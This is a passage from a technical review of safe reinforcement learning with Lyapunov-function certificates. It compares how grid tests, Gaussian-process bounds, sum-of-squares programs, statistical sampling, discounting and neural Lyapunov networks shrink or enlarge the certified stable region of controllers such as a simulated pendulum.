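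If v(x) = x² again, and the predicted next state is 0.1 with an interval from 0 to 0.2, the slope at 0.1 is 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03. But v is 0.04 at x = 0.2, so the bound is too low. The plotting code in the repository's one-dimensional example also evaluates the slope only at the predicted next state. This is harmless there because that example's v has the same steepness everywhere.

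For the pendulum, v is linear within each triangle of the 55 × 55 mesh. The shortcut therefore goes wrong only if the interval extends into a steeper triangle, which is most likely while the model is still uncertain. Taking the steepest slope among the triangles the interval touches would restore the guarantee and still be much less cautious than using a global constant.

### The Lyapunov candidate changes too

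In the theory, v is fixed before learning starts. The paper describes J as the candidate but doesn't discuss in detail what happens when the policy changes. In the code, *safe_learning* starts every round by recomputing J from the current model and policy. It then changes the policy with 200 gradient steps and certifies the new policy with the recomputed J. The candidate therefore changes in every round, and it is always computed for the policy from before the latest gradient steps.

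Each certificate is still sound, because the grid test is valid for any candidate that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A bad candidate makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe. According to a notebook comment, the candidate was chosen because the cost-to-go of the best policy is a Lyapunov function for that policy when nothing in the motion is random. With discounting, J falls in a step only if the cost of that step is more than 2 percent of J, and the check rejects states where it is not.

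The proof that the region never shrinks no longer holds when the candidate changes. The level sets of a new J have a different shape, so the new region can be larger than the old one and still leave out some of the old region's states. If the pendulum is in one of those states, the learner must not switch to the new policy yet. It can follow the old policy until the pendulum enters the new region, which will happen if the new region contains a neighbourhood of the target.

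The level c also stops measuring progress, because if J doubles everywhere, c doubles too and the region stays the same. One would have to compare the regions themselves to see whether they have grown. The notebook prints c at the start of every round, so it never prints the value after the last round.

The notebook omits the fallback to the previous policy. By default, the library lets the safe set shrink, and the loop continues with whatever policy results from gradient descent. To run on a real machine, the program would have to store each policy with its J and c.

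According to the safe_learning documentation, the program never has to verify the initial safe set again, even though the policy changes. The notebook therefore assumes, without proof, that each new network is stable on that set.

### What two simulated state components can show

In a simulation, unlike on a real machine, one can start the true system from any state, including those from which it falls, and so test whether the certified region lies inside the true one. A reviewer asked Berkenkamp and colleagues how they had computed the true region in their figure, but the public notebook does not contain that computation.

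The pendulum has only two state components, so the experiment cannot show whether the method scales. With the same spacing and ranges, the grid for a pendulum on a cart would have nine trillion points. At a million states per second, computing a single certificate would take 104 days, compared with three seconds for the pendulum. The same reviewer suspected a scaling problem and criticised the authors for dismissing it by remarking that policies can be computed offline. The repository includes a cart-pole notebook, but according to its description it only optimises a policy.

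The simulated system also meets assumptions that real machines often violate. The learner sees the exact state, nothing disturbs the motion, and the torque acts as commanded. Another reviewer doubted whether cost should be used to measure danger. If the lowest-cost states lie next to the dangerous ones, a single function can hardly describe both cost and danger. The pendulum experiment doesn't test this, because the lowest-cost state, upright and still, is also the safest.

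Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, find that these limits apply well beyond this method. They name high-dimensional systems and systems with a partly hidden state as the main obstacle to scaling. They report a decisive shift since 2017 from methods that learn a model of the dynamics, as this one does, to methods that work without one.

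Rerunning the experiment takes some effort today. The repository page, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), lists Python 2.7 and 3.5 as the tested versions, and the code requires an old release of a Gaussian-process library that is not on the standard Python package index. The code was last changed in February 2022. Other users had copied the repository 65 times by April 2025, but a copy is not an independent replication. The pendulum notebook sets no random seed, so the network's starting weights and the sampled states differ from run to run, and Berkenkamp and colleagues do not report how much the final region varies.

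## How much smaller than the true region is the certified one, and why?

In both pendulum experiments the certified region lay inside the true one, but neither paper reports what fraction of the true region it covered. Kushwaha and Biron list a related open problem, which is how to tell whether a method is too conservative because of the Lyapunov function, the grid and Lipschitz bounds, or the approximation of the system. Engineers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. More measurements improve the model and more computation allows a finer grid, but neither fixes a badly chosen Lyapunov function. For a system whose true region we know exactly, we can measure how much each cause shrinks the certified region.

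### Level sets of the wrong shape

In d independent copies of the earlier scalar example, each component x_i moves to 0.5x_i + 0.5x_i³. A component converges to zero exactly when it starts between −1 and 1, so the true region is a cube (for d = 2, a square). If v is the sum of the squares x_i², its level sets are balls. Inside the ball of radius 1, every nonzero component shrinks, so v falls. Any larger ball contains states (a, 0, …, 0) with a > 1, where v rises. The largest ball that v can certify therefore touches the faces of the cube but misses its corners.

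| components d | share of the cube that the ball fills | share that the set with x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴ ≤ 1 fills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 67% |
| 6 | 8% | 42% |

The ball reaches the boundary of the true region along every axis, so comparing volumes is a harsh way to judge it. Towards a corner in six dimensions, however, it extends only 41 percent of the way. No amount of data or computation recovers the rest of the region.

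The last column uses a different function, the sum of fourth powers. It also falls everywhere in the cube, and its level sets are closer to a cube, so they fill the corners better. But a fourth power is much flatter than a square near the target, which enlarges the hole around the target where the grid test fails. With a grid constant τ of 0.001 and a perfect model, the hole has a radius of 0.34 instead of 0.09. Higher powers fill the corners better still but make the hole larger. The next section covers fitting the function to the system automatically.

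### The other losses, one at a time

We now take d = 4, keep the squares, and add the remaining causes. On a sphere, v falls least at the states on the axes, so the ball of radius r passes if the scalar system's fall at r exceeds the fall the test requires. The table uses τ = 0.01 and assumes that an initial safe set covers the hole.

| what the test includes | fall in v required | share of the true region | what reduces the loss |
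|---|---|---|---|
| only the shape of the level sets | 0 | 30.8% | a different v |
| grid margin with the best possible constant, 2τ | 0.02 | 29.6% | a finer grid |
| grid margin with the product of Lipschitz constants, 6τ | 0.06 | 26.9% | tighter constants or a finer grid |
| model uncertainty of 0.01 in each component | about 0.08 | 25.6% | measurements |
| the same uncertainty, bounded by the steepest slope of v | 0.14 | 20.8% | tighter constants or measurements |

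The second and third rows differ because the general proof adds the sizes of two changes that partly cancel. At |x| = 1, the fall in v changes by only 2 per unit of distance, but the proof allows for 6.

In the last two rows, each component of the next state lies within 0.01 of its prediction. The fourth row uses the largest value of v over that box of possible next states. The fifth uses the looser bound from the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which comes to 2 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.08, about four times the true effect.

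The shape accounts for more of the loss here than everything else combined, but the smaller losses can suddenly become total. If the uncertainty in each component doubles to 0.02, the test in the last row requires v to fall by 0.22 in one step, slightly more than it does anywhere along an axis. No ball passes, and the certified share drops from 21 percent to nothing beyond the initial safe set. Well before that point, a little more data or a somewhat finer grid makes a large difference. Once the required fall is near zero, further improvements to either add almost nothing.

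### What the confidence multiplier costs in measurements

The uncertainty of 0.01 in the table is the confidence multiplier times the model's standard deviation, so a larger multiplier requires a smaller standard deviation. Measuring m times at one state with noise of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation there to about 0.1/√m. The number of measurements needed therefore grows with the square of the multiplier. For the values assumed in the first section (B_g = 1, σ = 0.1, γ_n = 10, δ = 0.05), the versions of the multiplier compare as follows.

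| multiplier | value | standard deviation needed | measurements at one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant used in both pendulum experiments | 2 | 0.005 | 400 |
| formula of the 2017 paper | 2.5 | 0.004 | 625 |
| the same, corrected for the regression actually used | 6.1 | 0.0016 | 3,700 |
| formula of the 2016 paper, at n = 50 | 990 | 0.00001 | 98 million |

The last row is still too low, because the 2016 formula of Berkenkamp and colleagues contains ln³(n/δ), which grows with the number of measurements n. If we include that growth when solving for n, and still hold γ_n at 10, we get almost five billion measurements.

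Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the factor of 400 between the two published formulas by proving a better theorem, without new data or extra computing. The 2016 experiment dropped the theoretical value because the older multiplier was so large. With 100 measurements it was 990, and the 2016 algorithm could hardly have expanded beyond its initial safe set.

Using the constant 2 instead of the corrected formula gives up the joint guarantee, as the previous section explained. The formula needs roughly nine times as many measurements, and the engineer still has to know B_g.

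### Local constants and adaptive grids

Both pendulum experiments used local Lipschitz constants instead of global ones. In the scalar example, this affects the hole far more than the outer edge. Near the target, both slopes that enter the constant shrink in proportion to |x|, so the margin shrinks too. With τ = 0.001, the radius of the hole drops from 0.09 to about 0.004, and it becomes proportional to τ instead of √τ. At the outer edge the local constant is still 6, because v and the dynamics are both steepest there. In a system that is steepest elsewhere, local constants would also enlarge the certified region at the outer edge.

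How reliable the certificate is then depends on where the local constants come from. The slope of v can be calculated, so a correct bound on it adds no uncertainty. The 2016 experiment also took local constants for the unknown dynamics from the Gaussian process's kernel, and these hold only with high probability. The chance that one of them is wrong therefore adds to the chance that a confidence interval is wrong.

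A uniform grid wastes most of its points. In the scalar example, v decreases by 0.22 at |x| = 0.73, where a cell could be 36 times as wide as one at the edge. Covering the states from 0.09 to 0.997 takes about 450 equal cells, but only about 50 if each cell is as wide as the decrease in v at its centre allows. The adaptive grid of Bobiti and Lazar reduces this waste by splitting only the cells that fail the decrease check.

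An adaptive grid saves more cells as the dimension grows, but the number it needs also grows. In the ball for d = 4, v never falls by more than 0.61 in one step, which limits the cell size. Even if every cell were as large as this limit allows, the ball would need at least 740,000 cells, compared with nearly eight billion in the uniform grid with τ = 0.01. For d = 6 the minimum is about two billion. An adaptive grid therefore makes a four-component system easy, but a six-component one is still barely feasible.

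The guarantee is as strong as with a uniform grid. It holds with certainty when the dynamics are known, and with probability 1 − δ when a Gaussian process models them.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic needs no Lipschitz constant. It evaluates the formula for the fall in v over a whole cell of states and gives a lower bound on the result. In the scalar example the fall is x² − (0.5x + 0.5x³)². For x between 0.7 and 0.8, the first term is at least 0.49 and the second at most about 0.43, so v falls by at least 0.05 throughout the cell. The Lipschitz test fails on the same cell because it requires the fall at the centre to exceed 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, and the fall there is only 0.22.

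The weakness of the method is that it treats each occurrence of x as a separate quantity. For x between 0.9 and 0.95 the first term is at least 0.81 and the second at most 0.82, so the test fails, although v falls by more than 0.08 everywhere in that range. The program can split the cell and try again. It can also rewrite the formula. The fall factors into

0.25 x² (1 − x²) (3 + x²)

and each factor is positive for every x between 0 and 1. In this form a single range from 0.01 to 0.99 passes at once.

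Such rewriting is rarely possible for a learned model. The mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum with one kernel term per measurement. Every term contains the state, and many terms cancel in the true sum but not in the interval bound. The bounds therefore get looser as data accumulate, and the program has to use smaller cells as the model becomes more accurate. The result is still a proof about the formula the program was given, provided the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

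### Sums of squares

The factored formula points to a method that dispenses with cells altogether. Let s(x) = 0.75x² + 0.25x⁴. Then the fall in v equals

s(x) (1 − x²)

The sum of squares s is never negative, and 1 − x² is positive inside the region, so the identity proves that v falls at every state between −1 and 1 except the target. This leaves no hole and no gap at the edge. The same argument works for the ball in any number of dimensions, because 1 − x_i² equals 1 minus the sum of all the squares, plus the squares of the other components. Of the losses in the table for d = 4, only the one due to shape remains.

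A program finds s by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It writes the unknown polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the state's components up to some degree, and searches for a suitable Q. In the present example z needs products up to the third degree, so it has 35 entries for d = 4, 1,771 for d = 20 and 21 million for d = 500. It grows far more slowly than a grid, but still too fast for large systems. The search may also fail even if v decreases everywhere, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

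The method requires polynomial dynamics, but even a pendulum's dynamics contain a sine. To handle such systems, Huang and Han (2021), in *On Estimating the Probabilistic Region of Attraction for Partially Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, approximate the known part of the dynamics with Chebyshev polynomials, whose error has a known bound, and add that error to the unknown part. They then learn the unknown part with a Gaussian process whose mean is forced to be a polynomial, while the kernel for the variance can be of another type.

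Huang and Han's method also allows the certified region to be something other than a level set of v. It adds a barrier function h and certifies the set where h is at least zero. Throughout that set, v must decrease, which brings the system to the target, and h must not decrease, which keeps the system inside the set. In the example with six components, one can keep the squares for v and choose h = 1 − (x₁⁴ + … + x₆⁴). The certified share then rises from 8 to 42 percent, without the large hole that fourth powers cause when they serve as the Lyapunov function. The program starts from the best level set of v and enlarges the region step by step, using the trace of h's coefficient matrix as a stand-in for volume.

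They report a larger region than the initial level set in their two simulated examples, but not its share of the true region. They state a probability of 0.95 to 0.97 for a system with two components and of 0.84 to 0.96 for one with three. These figures do not follow from their argument. The theorem they rely on bounds the distance between the true dynamics and the Gaussian process's mean, but their program checks the two conditions for the mean alone, as if that distance were zero. A state would pass if v falls by 0.01 according to the mean, even with an interval of ±0.2 around that value. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* avoids this problem by requiring the decrease for every model error within the interval, but it allows only polynomial kernels.

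The results also need an independent check, because semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers. In an introductory example with known dynamics, Huang and Han print a degree-four Lyapunov function that rises at the state (0.1, −0.025), so it certifies no level set containing that state. For the same system, x₁² + x₂² falls everywhere, so the true region is the whole plane. Evaluating the printed function at a few thousand states would have revealed the error.

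### Certificates from samples

For systems with hundreds of components, one can give up proof and look for violations by sampling, but sampling states at random works poorly. Suppose we wrongly claim that the ball of radius 1.01 in the six-component example lies in the region of attraction. Some trajectories from that ball diverge, but v rises at only about one in two million of its states, so a million random samples would miss every such state more than half the time.

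*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) therefore sends its samples towards the worst states. The system runs in continuous time with known dynamics. A local analysis has already certified a small level set around the target, and *SCORE* then checks whether v′, the rate of change of v, is negative in the ring between this set and a larger one.

1. The program starts many search points at random places in the ring. Each climbs towards larger values of v′, with random noise added at every step so that it can leave a local peak.
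2. It divides the final values of v′ into blocks and keeps only the largest of each block.
3. It fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many random numbers, much as the normal distribution describes their average. Under certain conditions the distribution has a finite upper end, which is the largest value of v′ anywhere in the ring.
4. It repeats the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound on this end. If the bound is below zero and the maxima fit the distribution well enough, the program accepts the level set.

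A search over levels then finds the largest set that passes. Rejecting a level is often quick because one state with positive v′ is enough.

Zanotta and colleagues tested the procedure on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards, a standard two-component system whose true region has an exactly known boundary. A sum-of-squares program certified 95 percent of the region. The statistical test, at a confidence level of 99 percent, accepted 83 percent with the same Lyapunov function and 37 percent with a simpler function of their own. Changing the check reduced the certified share by 12 percentage points and changing the function reduced it by another 46, so shape was the larger problem here too.

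In a second test, every method had ten minutes per system. The sum-of-squares program handled up to 20 components and the statistical test up to 500, at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent. Methods that check neural networks with a logical solver handled between 2 and 10. But the test system was linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix determine whether it is stable, and computing them for 500 components takes less than a second. If the system is stable, its true region is the entire space. The experiment therefore measures how long the statistical test takes, and gives little evidence of whether it would find a rare violation in a large nonlinear system.

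The estimated maximum may also be less reliable in high dimensions. According to their theorem, the shape parameter of the fitted distribution is −p/d, where d is the number of components and p is 2 for an ordinary smooth peak. The estimated maximum lies d/p scale units above the distribution's location, which is one unit for two components and 250 for 500 components. With 500 components, if the fitted shape were −0.002 instead of the correct −0.004, that distance would double to 500 units. Resampling widens the bound to allow for such errors, but only if the fitted model is right.

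Zanotta and colleagues call their result a conditional statistical certificate because the theory assumes that the search points have run long enough to settle into their long-run distribution. Nobody can confirm this from a finite run without a separate mathematical bound, and a good fit doesn't prove it either. The 99.99 percent is about the randomness of the program's own search, whereas the 1 − δ of a Gaussian process is about noise in the measurements. Someone who ran the search on a learned model would have to search for the largest upper bound on v′ and add the two failure probabilities.

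### Caution raises the price of getting started

Kushwaha and Biron say the 2017 method's main advantage is an explicit safe region that grows with data. They also say that Lipschitz bounds, grids and uncertainty intervals make the method conservative, that Gaussian processes are hard to scale to many dimensions, and that an initial safe policy or safe set is often needed. They call safe exploration without a certified starting point a critical gap, especially for real robots, where failures and resets are expensive.

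The two complaints are connected, because a more cautious test needs a larger initial safe set. In the four-component example with τ = 0.01, the hole around the target reaches |x| = 0.29 if the model is perfect. With an uncertainty of 0.01 in each component and the bound from the 2017 paper, it reaches 0.47. If the initial set is smaller than the hole, the program certifies nothing beyond the set, and the region cannot grow until measurements inside the set reduce the uncertainty. Tighter constants and a local proof near the target therefore help most when an engineer's model is so rough that they can vouch for only a small initial set.

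## How can a Lyapunov function be fitted to a given controller?

In the four-component example, the fixed shape of the level sets accounted for more of the lost region than all other causes combined. However, adding up the costs that a given policy incurs gives a function whose level sets have the right shape for that policy.

### The cost-to-go as a candidate

Let r(x) be the cost of one step from state x under the policy, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Without discounting, separating the first step of the cost-to-go J from the rest gives

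J(x) = r(x) + J(next state)

so J falls by exactly r(x) in every step. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this argument in their 2017 paper but print the resulting inequality the wrong way round, with J(x) at most equal to J at the next state. Their conclusion, that the cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function, is still correct wherever the sum is finite.

The sum is finite at every state from which the system returns to the target, provided that the cost decays quickly enough, and infinite at states from which the cost never approaches zero. The level sets J ≤ c therefore expand to fill the whole region of attraction as c grows. For example, in the system whose independent components each move from x to 0.5x + 0.5x³, with r equal to the sum of their squares, J(0.99) is 5.55 for a single component. With six components, the level set J ≤ 33.3 contains every state whose components all lie between −0.99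 and 0.99. These states make up 94 percent of the true region, while the best ball covers 8 percent.

But J becomes very steep towards the edge. At 0.99 its slope is 143, compared with 2 for x². If the program uses this slope as the constant L_v for the whole level set, the grid margin in one component rises from 6τ to about 430τ. With τ = 0.001, every grid point with |x| below about 0.66 then fails. A model uncertainty of 0.01 would add 1.43 to the upper bound, more than J falls in any step, so no grid point would pass. A cost-to-go is therefore useful in practice only with local slopes, which are small near the target because J is close to 4x²/3 there.

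### What discounting does to the candidate

With a discount factor γ below 1, such as the 0.98 of the 2017 pendulum experiment, the equation becomes J(x) = r(x) + γJ(next state). Rearranging it gives

J(next state) − J(x) = (1 − γ) J(next state) − r(x)

so J falls only where r(x) exceeds (1 − γ) J(next state). This right-hand side is a weighted average of all later costs, with weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. The discounted cost-to-go therefore falls at a state exactly when the present step costs more than the later steps do on average.

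If the cost shrinks at every step, the condition holds. The condition can fail if the system has to pass through states with higher cost before it recovers. An upright pendulum that is swinging outward has to do this if the cost depends mostly on the angle. Suppose the present step costs 1, the next ten cost 4 each, and all later ones cost nothing. Without discounting, J falls from 41 to 40 over the first step. With γ = 0.98 it falls from 36.9 to 36.6, but with γ = 0.9 it rises from 24.4 to 26.1. With γ = 0.9, the check would therefore reject a state from which the pendulum recovers.

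Discounting can also harm the controller itself, if the controller was chosen to minimise the discounted cost. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use an example from earlier work by Postoyan and co-authors. The system is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), and each step costs x² + u². With γ = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the state by 0.72 at every step. With γ = 0.3 it multiplies the state by 1.08, so the system drifts away from the target even though the policy is optimal for the discounted cost, because most of the cost of drifting comes late enough to be heavily discounted. The optimal policy stabilises the system only when γ is above 1/3.

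In *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) prove semiglobal practical stability for nonlinear systems under the optimal policy, given assumptions about how well the actions can control the state and how well the cost reflects the state. Roughly, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings the system from that set into that neighbourhood if the discount factor is close enough to 1. They prove stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions.

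### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

General conditions of this kind tend to require a larger γ than is necessary for stability. In the example with the threshold of 1/3, Postoyan's method adds a quadratic term to J and certifies stability only for γ above 0.809. The gap comes from the method. The state has a single component, so J is a multiple of x² and falls whenever |x| does. Checking J directly would therefore certify stability for every γ above 1/3.

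When the state has two components, J itself can fail as a Lyapunov function. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) study linear systems with quadratic costs. Their main example is a system that returns to the target without control. For each γ, they compute the optimal controller and check which tests can show that it is stable.

| test | discount factors that pass |
|---|---|
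| eigenvalues of the closed loop (exact) | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |
| J falls at every state | 0.97 and above |
| relaxed condition, which proves stability without a Lyapunov function | 0.30 and above |

For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal controller makes a stable system unstable. Between 0.12 and 0.97, the controller keeps the system stable, but its cost-to-go rises at some states.

The stability of a known linear system can be checked from its eigenvalues, without J. The example still matters because most nonlinear systems are nearly linear close to the target. In a linear system, a quadratic J that rises at x also rises at x/10 and x/100. If a machine behaves like this example near its target and γ is 0.95, J does not fall everywhere on any of its level sets, however small, and a finer grid or more data would not change that.

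de Brusse and colleagues show that adding a suitable quadratic term to J repairs the candidate exactly when the controller is stable. This is less of a shortcut than it seems. Any quadratic function equals γJ plus some other quadratic term, so the search for the added term is a search through all quadratic functions, in which J gives no particular help.

Long and colleagues combine an added term with a weaker decrease condition. They require only that a weighted average of v over the next M steps be below its current value, with weights that average at least 1. At least one of the M values is then below the current one, but v may rise in between. In the example with the threshold of 1/3, looking two steps ahead lowers the certified bound from 0.809 to 0.623, and looking further ahead brings it closer to 1/3. For nonlinear systems, they use one neural network for the added term and learn weights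 that depend on the state. They report certifying policies trained with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated benchmark tasks.

The weaker condition is less convenient for a learner that has to stay inside a certified region. If v may rise for a few steps, the system may leave the level set V(c) and come back later, so V(c) is not a region of attraction in the sense used here. If a Gaussian process models the dynamics, the program also has to predict several steps ahead, which the one-step condition was meant to avoid.

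### A network that is positive by construction

Instead of computing a cost, one can fit a flexible function to the region directly. Richards and colleagues do this in discrete time for a fixed policy, with the Lyapunov candidate

v(x) = φ₁(x)² + φ₂(x)² + … + φ_D(x)²

where φ₁ to φ_D are the outputs of a neural network. A sum of squares is never negative, so v is a valid candidate if the network outputs all zeros at the target and nowhere else.

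The network has this property if each layer has it. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each component of the result. There are no constant offsets, so zero always maps to zero. For the converse, the activation must be zero only at zero, which is true of tanh and of the leaky ReLU. (The ordinary ReLU is zero for all negative inputs, so it doesn't qualify.) The matrix W must not map any nonzero input to zero either. To ensure this, Richards and colleagues build W from two blocks stacked on top of each other:

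top block: GᵀG + εI

bottom block: H

The matrices G and H contain the trainable parameters, and ε is a small positive constant. GᵀG has no negative eigenvalues, so all eigenvalues of the top block are at least ε, and the block maps no nonzero input to zero. The bottom block adds outputs when a layer is wider than the one before. A layer can't be narrower than the one before, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always maps some nonzero input to zero.

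The function v is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever values training gives to G and H. A sum-of-squares polynomial has the same form, with products of the state's components in place of the network's outputs. An engineer has to choose those products in advance, while the network learns its features.

Training encourages v to decrease along trajectories, which this construction does not guarantee. The grid test from the earlier sections then finds the largest level set on which v decreases.

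### Training as classification

Scaling v by a constant leaves the family of level sets unchanged, so Richards and colleagues fix the level at 1 and train the network until V(1) matches the true region of attraction. The task then amounts to sorting states into two classes. A state inside the true region should have v below 1, and a state outside should have v above 1. For a sampled state x the loss has two parts:

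- If x is on the wrong side, the loss is the distance |v(x) − 1|.
- If x belongs to the true region and v rises in the next step, there is an additional loss of λ times the rise, divided by v(x).

Suppose λ = 1,000, the value in the experiment. A safe state with v = 1.3 whose next state has v = 1.2 adds 0.3 to the loss. A safe state with v = 0.5 whose next state has v = 0.51 is classified correctly, but adds 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 20. A rise in v from an unsafe state adds nothing, because v does not need to decrease outside the region.

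The large λ and the division by v(x) both help enforce the decrease condition near the target, where v and its changes are tiny. Richards and colleagues observed that the certified region could shrink during training because the condition, once satisfied, began to fail there. They also chose a loss that stops penalizing a state as soon as it is on the correct side of the region's boundary. The more common hinge loss penalizes even states on the correct side if they are too close to the boundary, which doesn't suit a region that contains states arbitrarily close to it.

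The correct labels depend on the true region of attraction, which is still unknown, so the training loop estimates them from the region certified so far.

1. The program finds the largest certified level set V(c) for the current network.
2. It samples states from a larger level set, V(αc), where α is greater than 1.
3. It simulates each sampled state for T steps under the policy. If the state ends up in V(c), it gets the label "safe", and otherwise "unsafe".
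4. It updates the network by gradient descent on these labels and goes back to step 1.

A "safe" label is correct if V(c) is a true region of attraction and the simulation is accurate, because a system that enters V(c) converges to the target. An "unsafe" label can be wrong, since a state may need more than T steps to reach V(c). As V(c) grows, states reach it in fewer steps, so the program can correct such labels in later rounds. Wrong labels cannot make the certificate unsafe, because the program rechecks the decrease condition after every update.

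### The pendulum with a torque limit

Richards and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated pendulum with time steps of 0.01 seconds. The policy was a linear quadratic regulator designed for the linearised pendulum without a torque limit, with its output then clipped at the limit. The network for v had three layers of 64 tanh units.

After 18 updates of ten gradient steps each, the level set had taken on the slanted, elongated shape of the true region and covered most of it. They write that the covered fraction approaches 1, but they only plot it and give no final percentage. The certified level rose and fell as it approached 1. They estimated the true region by simulating the system from every state on a grid and counting the states that converged.

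For the same policy, the network certified a larger region than either of two other candidates, the quadratic function from the regulator design and a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial. The polynomial certified only a small region, even though it is more flexible than the quadratic function.

The reason is the torque limit. Within a band of states around the target, the motor delivers the torque that the regulator commands. Outside this band it delivers only its maximum, so the graph of torque against state has a kink at the border. No polynomial has such a kink, so Richards and colleagues computed the sum-of-squares candidate for a pendulum with an unlimited motor and a polynomial approximation of the sine. The resulting function decreases at states from which an unlimited motor would bring the pendulum back, but with the real motor it increases at some of these states. A level set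 that contains even one of them fails the check.

This comparison is not a fair test of sum-of-squares methods in general. The limited motor has three modes: full torque in each direction and the linear regulator in between. Each mode is polynomial once the sine is approximated, so a sum-of-squares program could impose the decrease condition on each one separately. The experiment does show that the network needs neither the approximation nor the split into modes, because training uses only the inputs and outputs of the dynamics.

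Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the loop doesn't guarantee that the certified region grows at every update or converges to the true region, or that the level c reaches 1. Gradient descent can also get stuck. Their experiment covers only one simulated system, with two components and known dynamics.

### Learning the cost-to-go with a Gaussian process

A Lyapunov function can also be fitted to the cost-to-go instead of the region's outline. Bobiti and Lazar had used the cost accumulated over a fixed number of steps as a candidate v. For strongly nonlinear systems, this number has to be large, so the formula for v nests the dynamics inside themselves many times and takes a lot of computation to bound. In *Local Asymptotic Stability Analysis and Region of Attraction Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, Lederer and Hirche (Technical University of Munich, 2019) avoid long trajectories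 by fitting a Gaussian process to the infinite sum of costs.

Here the Gaussian process models the cost-to-go, and the dynamics f are known. Nobody can measure J directly, but the equation

J(x) − γ J(f(x)) = r(x)

says what a particular combination of two of its values must be. If J is a Gaussian process with kernel k, this combination is one too, and its kernel is

k(x, x′) − γ k(x, f(x′)) − γ k(f(x), x′) + γ² k(f(x), f(x′))

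The known costs r at N sample states therefore serve as measurements of the combination. Ordinary regression with the new kernel gives N weights, and the fitted J is a weighted sum of the terms k(x_i, x) − γk(f(x_i), x). Each sample requires only one step of the dynamics. The fit satisfies the equation exactly at the sample states and approximately in between. Lederer and Hirche do not use the posterior variance, so the Gaussian process is just a flexible way of interpolating.

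Because of the errors between samples, the fitted J is usually not zero at the target and may rise near it. Lederer and Hirche therefore prove a theorem with much weaker conditions on the function. Let S be a set in which the system is already known to converge to the target, and let D be the set of states at which the fitted function v falls by at least some ε > 0. Let c be the lowest value of v at any state outside both D and S that the system can reach from D in one step. Then the system converges to the target from every state in D with v below c.

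From such a state, v falls below c, so by the definition of c the next state must be in D or S. The rest of the proof resembles Bobiti and Lazar's for the ring around a safe set. Because v has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the system eventually enters S. The function v doesn't have to be positive or zero at the target, but it can enlarge S only if its lowest value over the states reachable from D in one step occurs in S.

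They also claim in their theorem that the system never leaves the combined set because it never leaves S, but convergence from S does not imply that the system stays in S. In their experiment, S is the ball of radius 0.5 around the target, and the state (0, 0.3, 0.4) on its surface moves in one step to (0, 0.43, 0.36), 0.56 from the target. All states in the combined set still converge, but a learner that relies on staying inside the set should use an S that the system cannot leave, such as a level set of a local Lyapunov function.

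### Why a smaller discount factor helped the fit

Fitting J gives a reason to discount that does not arise for the exact J. With γ = 1, the equation requires the fitted function to fall by r(x) in every step, even along trajectories that run away from the target. The exact cost-to-go is infinite there, but a fitted function is finite everywhere, so it takes low values far outside the region of attraction. These low values lower c and shrink the certified region. With γ below 1, the cost-to-go can be finite on such trajectories. J does not fall along them if the cost never decreases, because the average later cost is then at least the present one.

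Lederer and Hirche prove that J is finite everywhere if the cost grows by at most a factor a per step and γ is below 1/a. The decrease condition, however, is easier to meet when γ is close to 1. They chose γ = 0.9 by trial because it gave the largest regions.

### Boxes instead of a uniform grid

To find D, their program splits the boxes that fail, as Bobiti and Lazar's adaptive grid does, but it uses a separate slope bound for each box. Another pass finds the level c from the boxes that still fail when they are too small to be worth splitting again.

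The slope bound uses the shape of the squared-exponential kernel. As a function of x, each kernel term is a bump centred on a sample state, and it is steepest one length scale from the centre on either side. The program can therefore find the largest and smallest slope of each bump within a box, multiply them by the bump's weight and add up the results. As with interval arithmetic, more samples make this bound looser.

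Lederer and Hirche analysed a test system with three state variables in a cube of side 3. With the cost-to-go fitted to 729 sample states, nine along each axis, the certified region had a volume of 2.77. Bobiti and Lazar's older candidate with four steps gave 0.59, and more steps would have taken too much computing time. Both volumes include the ball S, which was known at the start and has a volume of 0.52. The older candidate enlarged that region by about 13 percent, while the fitted cost-to-go made it more than five times as large. The true region, estimated by simulation and plotted in cross-section, is larger still. Lederer and Hirche attribute the gap to regression errors and give no volume for the true region.

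Training the network requires the dynamics to simulate sampled states, and fitting the cost-to-go requires them to compute f(x) at each sample. When the dynamics come from measurements, Richards and colleagues suggest training on the Gaussian process's mean prediction. This is sound as long as the final check uses the upper confidence bound. They describe combining this approach with the 2017 algorithm as a way to enlarge the safe region faster, but they did not test it.

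## How are a Lyapunov function and a policy learned together?

Training the policy along with the Lyapunov function v can enlarge the region of attraction itself, because gradient descent can then fix a violation of the decrease condition by changing either v or the action. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) alternated between updating the policy and updating v. Later methods train the weights of both on a single loss and replace the certification grid with a verifier.

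### One loss for both networks

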